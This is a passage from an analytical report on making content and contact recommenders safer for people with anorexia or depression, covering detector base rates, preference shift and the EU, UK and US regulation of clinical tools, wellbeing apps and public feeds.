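Social platforms also suggest accounts to follow, and re-ranking these is more delicate because the risky "items" are other people. In *Enhancing contact recommendation in social platforms through mental health awareness*, Ramírez-Cifuentes, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) studied this problem among Spanish-speaking Twitter users with anorexia. They focused on people in the contemplation stage, who know they have a problem but are undecided about changing.

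The researchers first measured Twitter's own suggestions. They created 20 test accounts and had each follow 50 others, with the same mix of harmful and harmless accounts that real users in this stage followed. Twitter then suggested 50 accounts to each test account. On average, 73.7% of these were harmful, for instance because they promoted extreme diets or anorexia, and only 1% supported recovery.

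The alternative system scores each candidate account as follows:

score = harmlessness × (shared interests + network overlap) / 2

Harmlessness is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the account is harmless. The formula multiplies by this estimate, so an account with an estimate of 0 scores zero, however much it has in common with the user. RankAid subtracts a penalty instead, so a very relevant item can still be recommended. The account recommender also filters candidates beforehand and reserves some places for accounts that support recovery, such as treatment centres and psychologists.

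For 20 real Twitter profiles, three annotators judged which suggestions the user would probably follow. The table compares the top 20 suggestions from an ordinary method, based on shared interests, with those from the safer system.

| Share of the top 20 suggestions | Ordinary method | Safer system |
|---|---|---|
| User would probably follow (precision) | 58% | 41% |
| Harmless | 14% | 69% |
| Harmless, and user would probably follow | 3% | 24% |
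| Harmful, and user would probably follow | 55% | 17% |

The share of harmless accounts rose by 55 percentage points, to almost five times its earlier level, though the paper's abstract gives the gain as 55%. Harmful accounts still made up 31% of the top 20, but only 5% of the top five. The researchers consider the loss of precision reasonable, and the table supports this view because the follows that disappeared were mostly of harmful accounts.

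They also asked 22 people from a recovery centre, most of them well advanced in treatment, which accounts they would have followed during the contemplation stage. These participants would have followed 17% of the ordinary method's top 15 suggestions and 20% of the safer system's, almost none of which were harmful. Making the suggestions safer therefore did not make them less appealing to this group, although people who have nearly recovered may not remember accurately what once appealed to them. Neither test showed whether anyone's health would improve.

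Apart from food, exercise and other topics close to the illness, music was one of the survey participants' strongest interests. A recommender could use an interest like that to find harmless accounts people would want, without sending them a stream of treatment advice.

### When tastes change

These methods all adjust the current list of recommendations, but that list may influence what the user wants later. In the model by Chee and colleagues, a penalty for harm has no effect if users' tastes are fixed. An invented example shows how this differs when tastes change.

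Suppose a platform can recommend either a dark thriller or a comedy, both harmless. Users accept the recommendation with probability c, which is 0.8 for the thriller and 0.7 for the comedy. Anyone who refuses looks elsewhere and picks something harmful with probability h. The platform gives harm a weight λ of 10, so each film's value is c − 10 × (1 − c) × h.

| Film | c | h, if tastes stay fixed | Value | h, after tastes have changed | Value |
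|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark thriller | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Comedy | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

If the platform assumes that tastes are fixed, it recommends the thriller, and a heavier penalty only increases the thriller's advantage over the comedy. But if watching a run of thrillers gradually gives users a taste for something more extreme, the comedy is the better choice. The penalty is the same in both cases, but it fails in the first because the platform uses the wrong value of h.

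Chee and colleagues' method chooses a list by taking into account how changes to it would shift the user's tastes. They prove that a more obvious method can fall short of the best solution by any amount. That method chooses the best list for the user's current tastes, calculates where those tastes will settle, and chooses again. Because each round treats tastes as fixed while choosing the list, it picks the most clickable one, whatever the weight on harm. In a simulation with action films, Chee and colleagues' method raised the acceptance rate from 77.8% to 81.0% and cut harmful choices from 7.1% to 5.5%, compared with a policy that ignored changing tastes.

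These results come from users simulated from film ratings and depend on the assumption that people come to like whatever they last chose. Someone who has had enough of grim films might instead turn away from them.

Even so, the model gives operators a reason to worry about RankAid's loss of accuracy, because the chance of a harmful choice elsewhere is (1 − c) × h. If h is 0.1 and a safer but duller list lowers c from 0.8 to 0.5, that chance rises from 2% to 5%. A person who gives up on a list of cheerful comedies may go to a site with no safeguards, and the operator would still record a fall in harmful exposure to zero in its own figures.

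### How the system would know who is at risk

RankAid depends on other software to estimate each user's vulnerability. Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag the wrong people if few users are at risk. Suppose that 2% of a platform's users are at risk. The detector recognises 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users, 200 are at risk. The detector flags 160 of them and misses 40. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. The share of flagged users who are really at risk is

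160 / (160 + 490) = 0.25

or about one in four. The result depends heavily on how common the problem is among the users.

| Users at risk | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |
| 200 in 10,000 (2%) | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 1,000 in 10,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 5,000 in 10,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% |

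The first row might describe a rare illness on a public platform, and the last might describe a specialist clinic's app. Every row uses the same detector, so good results in a clinic are weak evidence of how reliable its flags will be on social media.

The anorexia study has the same problem. Its detector for the contemplation stage had 94% precision and 94% recall, but Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues tested it on only 17 cases and 150 controls. Those percentages correspond to finding 16 of the 17 cases and wrongly flagging one control. With so few cases, the true recall could be as low as about 71%. Cases also made up about a tenth of the test group, a far higher share than a platform would have. If one user in 1,000 were in this stage and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in eight flagged users would be a true case.

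The test was also easier than real use would be. The controls were random Twitter users, most of whom presumably seldom write about eating disorders. The researchers excluded people in treatment and people who had recovered, who may use much of the same vocabulary. To evaluate the recommendations, they chose the 20 profiles the detector was most certain about and checked them by hand, so its mistakes could not affect the results.

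Some detectors rely on much weaker evidence. De Biasio and colleagues classified users as potentially depressed if they scored high on neuroticism and low on extraversion and conscientiousness. Only 1.5% of users met these conditions, although the paper cites an estimate that depression affects about 7% of the population. If the rate among these users was similar, the method missed at least three quarters of those with depression. The researchers acknowledge that it could both miss users who are depressed and flag users who are not.

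Viewing behaviour is hard to interpret too. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* describes the line between consuming distressing content and seeking recovery as "algorithmically ambiguous". A detector that relies on topics could therefore flag someone who is recovering well and reads about recovery every day, and miss someone in crisis who watches football videos for distraction.

### Protecting flagged users or everyone

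Detection errors reduce the protection that re-ranking offers. In the film simulation, harmful films made up 9.2% of the ordinary top ten and none of the top ten for users at high vulnerability. If a detector recognises 80% of the people at risk, harmful films would average 1.8% of the top ten across everyone at risk, because the missed 20% would still get the ordinary list. That is a large improvement, but the 40 missed people in the example would get no protection, and they may be the ones who say least about how they feel.

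Applying the same protection to everyone would cover those 40 people without anyone having to guess who is ill, but it would also change the recommendations of 9,800 people who are not at risk. At a vulnerability of 0.56, which was enough to remove the harmful films, NDCG was 26% lower. All users would get these worse rankings without the detector, compared with 6.5% of users with it. Of those 650 people, 490 would not be at risk.

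The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to people after the system flags them. A false alarm does little damage if it only means that someone sees *Toy Story* above *Heat*, but it is much more serious if the platform hides a user's friends, alerts a school or keeps the label for years. If one flag in four is correct, an operator could justify a mild, temporary change to the ranking, but hardly a restriction that users can't see or undo.

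Privacy is a concern even when the flag is correct. To estimate vulnerability, a platform has to infer from posts, searches or viewing habits something about a person's mental health that they may not have told anyone. It then stores that conclusion, which staff could misuse and hackers could steal. The recommendations can also reveal it, since a partner or parent who sees the person's feed suddenly fill with comforting films and treatment centres may guess why.

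Stigma and the loss of peer support are particularly hard to avoid when a system recommends people. To train their classifier, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues labelled as harmful all 171 users in the two earliest stages of anorexia, including those who had begun to recognise their problem. They reasonably wanted to avoid recommending accounts likely to promote the illness, but they based the label on people's condition rather than on a judgement of their individual posts. A system trained this way would keep apart two people who both want to get better and might help each other.

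Accounts run by treatment centres can't fully replace other people's posts about their own struggles, which participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops valued. But peers can reinforce an illness, and the paper on anorexia cites research in which people with eating disorders turned to social platforms for weight-loss tips as well as support. A better system would judge what an account posts rather than whether its owner is ill. This classification task is harder and would need regular checks because people's posts change as they recover or relapse.

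An operator could sensibly match the strength of each measure to the quality of the information behind it. It could apply a small penalty to the riskiest items for everybody, which requires no health data and helps people a detector would miss. It could remove items completely when a user has named a trigger, as NEON's blocking controls do, because the user's own request is far better evidence than a guess. If the operator also wants to estimate vulnerability, it should ask for consent, limit the effect to a stronger penalty that expires after a few days, and let users switch it off. While the penalty is active, recovery communities and other peer support should remain easy to find.

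## Which rules apply to clinical recommenders and public feeds

The law requires some operators to adopt safeguards like these. Which law applies depends mainly on what the operator says the software is for and whether the public can post material on it. How much the recommendations could hurt someone often matters less. A hospital tool, a wellbeing app and a public video feed could all show a depressed person the same upsetting video, but their operators would have very different legal duties.

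### A hospital tool that picks paintings

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or alleviating a disease. The intended purpose is what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. A tool sold to relieve anxiety or post-traumatic stress after intensive care would therefore probably be a device, but the same software probably would not be if the company offered it to patients as a pleasant way to browse the National Gallery.

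National regulators explain the test in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). In a draft from May 2025, the software must do more than store, transmit or simply search for information, and it must act for the benefit of individual patients. The draft says explicitly that the risk of harm is not a criterion. Its examples of devices include virtual reality therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder and software that recommends personalised exercises for joint or muscle pain. (The Commission published the final revision in June 2025, and a manufacturer should check any example against that version.)

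Risk matters at the next stage, when the manufacturer classifies the device. Under Rule 11 of the EU regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A painting is unlikely to cause death, but the manufacturer would have to consider how a battle scene could affect a patient with severe post-traumatic stress.

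An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale. The manufacturer needs a risk assessment, technical documentation, clinical evidence for its claims and a plan for monitoring the device in use. The two painting trials would be weak clinical evidence because neither had an untreated control group. The manufacturer must also assess the effect of later changes, such as replacing ResNet with another image network.

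Article 5(5) of the EU regulation exempts a health institution, such as a hospital, from some of these requirements when it makes and uses its own device, provided that it doesn't transfer the device to another organisation and that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The institution must still meet the general safety requirements, document the design and review experience from clinical use.

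Great Britain applies a similar definition but also tests what the software does. Under *Device characterisation, regulatory qualification and classification*, published by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), mental health software must have both a medical purpose and what the agency calls high functionality to qualify as a medical device. Recommendation by a National Health Service provider can imply a medical purpose, whatever the manufacturer writes on its website. Functionality is low if the software only shows fixed content, like a digital book in which the reader picks a chapter. It is high if the output is personalised or the software processes information with AI.

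The painting tool may or may not be a medical device, depending on how it chooses pictures. If an expert has approved three pictures for each starting painting and the software only displays them, it seems comparable to a digital book and may not be a device. If it uses a neural network to rank the whole collection for each patient, it probably is one. It would then most likely be in class I in Great Britain, so the manufacturer could certify the product itself and register it with MHRA. Northern Ireland applies the EU regulation, under which MHRA expects almost all mental health software that counts as a device to be at least class IIa.

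The British rules are changing, however. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* describes draft regulations with revised classification rules, which the law firm expected the government to adopt in late 2026. The European Commission also proposed changes to the EU's device regulation in December 2025, and the European Parliament's public health committee has since put forward amendments, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

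In the United States, the answer depends partly on who sees the list. Federal law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

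A tool that suggests paintings to a therapist might qualify, but it would have difficulty meeting the fourth criterion, because a therapist can learn very little about the reason for a suggestion from a cosine similarity between two long lists of numbers. The manufacturer could argue that the therapist can judge the painting by looking at it, but looking at it does not show why it should help this patient.

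A tool that sends its recommendations straight to patients does not qualify for this exclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that the agency's other digital health policies continue to apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Some of those policies are lenient, so such software may count as a device and still not need the agency's approval. The January 2026 revision relaxed the criterion on recommendations to health professionals, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, but it did not extend the exclusion to software for patients.

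The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties, for high-risk AI. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment, so a class IIa painting recommender would qualify. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they were postponed because the technical standards and assessment systems were not ready.

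Once the duties apply, the manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Two provisions are particularly relevant to unsuitable content. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too much.

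### A wellbeing app that suggests exercises

Small differences in wording can decide whether device law applies to a wellbeing app. The table applies the British test to several products, most of them from the MHRA's examples.

| What the product claims or does | Likely result in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| Helps with poor sleep, but only below the level of a diagnosable condition | No medical purpose, so not a device |
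| Improves sleep and can prevent depression | Medical purpose |
| Reduces stress in people with epilepsy | Medical purpose |
| Asks three simple questions and suggests a sleep module because the user slept badly | Low functionality, so not a device even with a medical purpose |
| Combines smartwatch data with answers in a complex calculation and suggests exercise or social activity | High functionality, so a device if it has a medical purpose |

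The fourth product counts as low functionality only if user studies show that typical users can spot and check a wrong result without help. Manufacturers seeking European certification also cannot use this concession. Ginger's matching of cards to sign-up answers would probably fail the test, because few users could check how the software had combined six coaches' marks.

A disclaimer is not always enough. In another of the agency's examples, a company states on its website that its app improves wellbeing but suggests on social media that the app reduces the risk of depression. The company must either treat the app as a medical device or remove the suggestion. It must also act if doctors regularly recommend the app to people with moderate depression. The operator therefore has to check both its own marketing and how people use the product.

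A safeguard can count towards software being classed as a medical device. In one MHRA example, AI tags posts on a peer support forum that may trigger distress, and users filter out the ones they want to avoid. MHRA considers this high functionality because neither users nor moderators can check all the tags, so a mistake could expose someone to a distressing post. NEON's warnings would be easier to defend on this point because humans check them, but its recommender would still need assessing.

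An EU manufacturer faces stricter rules if the app claims to treat depression. The draft European guidance lists an app that tracks symptoms and offers exercises and videos "individually chosen based on the patient’s input" as an example of a medical device. Its class may depend on whether a professional chooses the therapy. In one of the Medical Device Coordination Group's examples, cognitive therapy software that diagnoses the patient's condition and adapts the treatment to that diagnosis by itself is in class III, the same class as artificial heart valves. If a specialist chooses the therapy based on the software's output, the software is in class IIa.

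This gives companies a strong reason to add clinician review, but the law could also reward clinicians who approve suggestions without reading them. To guard against this, companies should record how often clinicians change a suggestion.

US law does not treat software as a medical device if it is intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. Acceptable claims include promoting relaxation and managing stress, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). Under its policy on mobile medical applications, the Food and Drug Administration also does not intend to enforce device requirements against apps that help people with diagnosed conditions such as depression maintain their coping skills, for example by offering a "skill of the day". An app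 that suggests familiar breathing exercises may fit this policy, but not if it claims to replace therapy.

A wellbeing app that isn't a medical device usually also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. One exception is an app that infers emotions from faces or voices, because the Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data as a high-risk use. The duties for stand-alone systems on that list now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An app that infers sadness from typed messages doesn't meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition, even if its guesses are equally intrusive and less accurate.

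The laws on public feeds also don't cover an app whose operator supplies all the exercises and whose users can't post anything. Such an app is not an online platform under the EU Digital Services Act or a user-to-user service under the UK Online Safety Act. General consumer and data protection law still applies, but neither requires the operator to check whether a cheerful exercise could hurt a recently bereaved user.

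### A public video feed used by people with depression

TikTok is not a medical device, even when people with depression use it, because the company does not offer it as a treatment. The main EU law for public feeds is the Digital Services Act, which imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess their systemic risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must cover the recommender's design.

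Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include changing the recommender. The platform must keep the documents behind each assessment for three years, pay for an independent audit every year and publish reports on the results. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The law sets no maximum number of depressive videos in a row, so a company can comply in different ways, and a regulator has to argue about whether the company's measures were adequate.

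Every platform except the smallest must also explain the main criteria its recommender uses. The largest must offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. This could help someone whose feed has filled with grief videos, but an unprofiled feed, such as a list of the country's most popular videos, might still contain unsuitable ones. A user in crisis also has to find the setting and keep it on. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the setting easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from reverting to the profiled feed.

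Article 28 requires platforms accessible to children to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 advise platforms to stop recommenders from drawing children into long runs of harmful content. They also advise giving more weight to what children say they want than to signals from their behaviour, such as watch time. This addresses the weakness that the January 2026 audit of TikTok exposed. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

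The UK Online Safety Act is more specific about content. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks they pose to children, including risks from their algorithms. They must also use proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

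Ofcom's codes for protecting children took effect on 25 July 2025. They recommend that risky services keep content likely to belong to these categories out of children's feeds, even before a moderator has confirmed what it is. Ofcom also identified content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair as a separate risk, and said platforms should make it less prominent. An operator may use other measures if it can show that they meet the legal duty, and it must keep records of its choices.

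The legal definition does not cover recovery stories that describe an eating disorder without encouraging one, but a classifier that detects only the topic could remove them anyway.

### Enforcement and access to data

The most relevant European case concerns the design of the feed as a whole. On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm to users, including children and vulnerable adults. It suggested that TikTok would need to change the recommender and add effective screen-time breaks. The preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and TikTok can respond before any final decision.

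In April 2025 Ofcom opened its first investigation into an individual service under the Online Safety Act. The service was an online suicide forum, and the investigation concerned illegal content and the provider's risk assessment, not a feed recommending harmful posts. American courts have dealt with the issue through injury claims. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. Her case concerned addictive design more than any particular video.

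None of these proceedings settles when recommending lawful self-harm or eating disorder content to an individual becomes illegal. Such a case would need the platform's records of what it recommended to that person. British law now makes such records easier to obtain when a child dies, because Ofcom can require platforms to supply information for a coroner's investigation. That power does not cover adult deaths.

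Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers in the EU request wider access to platform data. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study systemic risks or measures against them. If the regulator approves, it asks the platform for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have access to the data, or if releasing it would seriously compromise security or confidential information. The detailed procedure has applied since 29 October 2025.

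This could give researchers the internal logs that auditors with simulated accounts lack. A separate rule gives qualifying researchers access to data that is public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing that access.

The UK's Online Safety Act contains no equivalent scheme, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one through regulations. Neither system covers a wellbeing app with no medical claims or public posts, so outsiders need the operator's consent to study its recommendations.

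### Adults in crisis and apps without medical claims

Most of the specific British protections against lawful suicide and self-harm content end when a child turns 18. Duties on illegal content, such as posts that encourage suicide or serious self-harm, still cover adults. The largest services must also offer adults tools to reduce how much lawful suicide and self-harm content they see, once Ofcom has placed the service in the relevant category. In the EU, risk assessments must consider adults' mental well-being, but an adult in crisis has no right to a safer feed.

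The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, in force since February 2025, has a similar limit. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and applies only where a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A person with long-term depression may count as disabled, but someone whose partner died last week may not fit any of the three groups. Even for people who do, ordinary recommendations may not distort behaviour enough for the ban to apply.

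The argument for extending children's protections to adults is that suicidal crises occur at any age, and a feed can respond to an adult's distress the same way. The objection is that adults are entitled to read lawful material, including bleak accounts that make them feel less alone, and platforms might suppress such accounts for fear of fines. The British government removed proposed duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults from the Online Safety Bill in 2022 over free speech concerns. Limiting the duty to adults in crisis would avoid changing everyone's feed, but platforms would have to infer users' mental state, which would bring errors and privacy risks.

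Regulating how feeds are designed would avoid much of this conflict. The law could require feeds to let any user turn off a subject, keep it off and reset recommendations without giving a reason. It could also require feeds to limit long runs of posts on the same distressing theme, while letting adults lift that limit. Neither measure requires a diagnosis or the removal of posts, but both depend on the platform recognising the subject.

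The argument for closing the gap for wellbeing apps is that people with the same illness may use two almost identical products, one regulated and one not, because only one company admits to treating depression. Device law can reward a company for saying less about who uses its app. But requiring a notified body to assess every library of breathing exercises would be expensive and might drive useful, low-risk services off the market. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems and sees the postponement as only buying time. That criticism is not about wellbeing apps, but it would apply more strongly if lawmakers put a meditation library in the same category as diagnostic software.

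A smaller set of duties seems easier to justify. Any app that recommends content for mental well-being could be required to screen its catalogue, let users block subjects, provide a way to report distress and review items that repeatedly cause it. An operator with a few hundred items could do this without a clinical trial. The duties could depend on what the app offers and who foreseeably uses it, so that an operator could no longer avoid them just by leaving the word "depression" out of its marketing.
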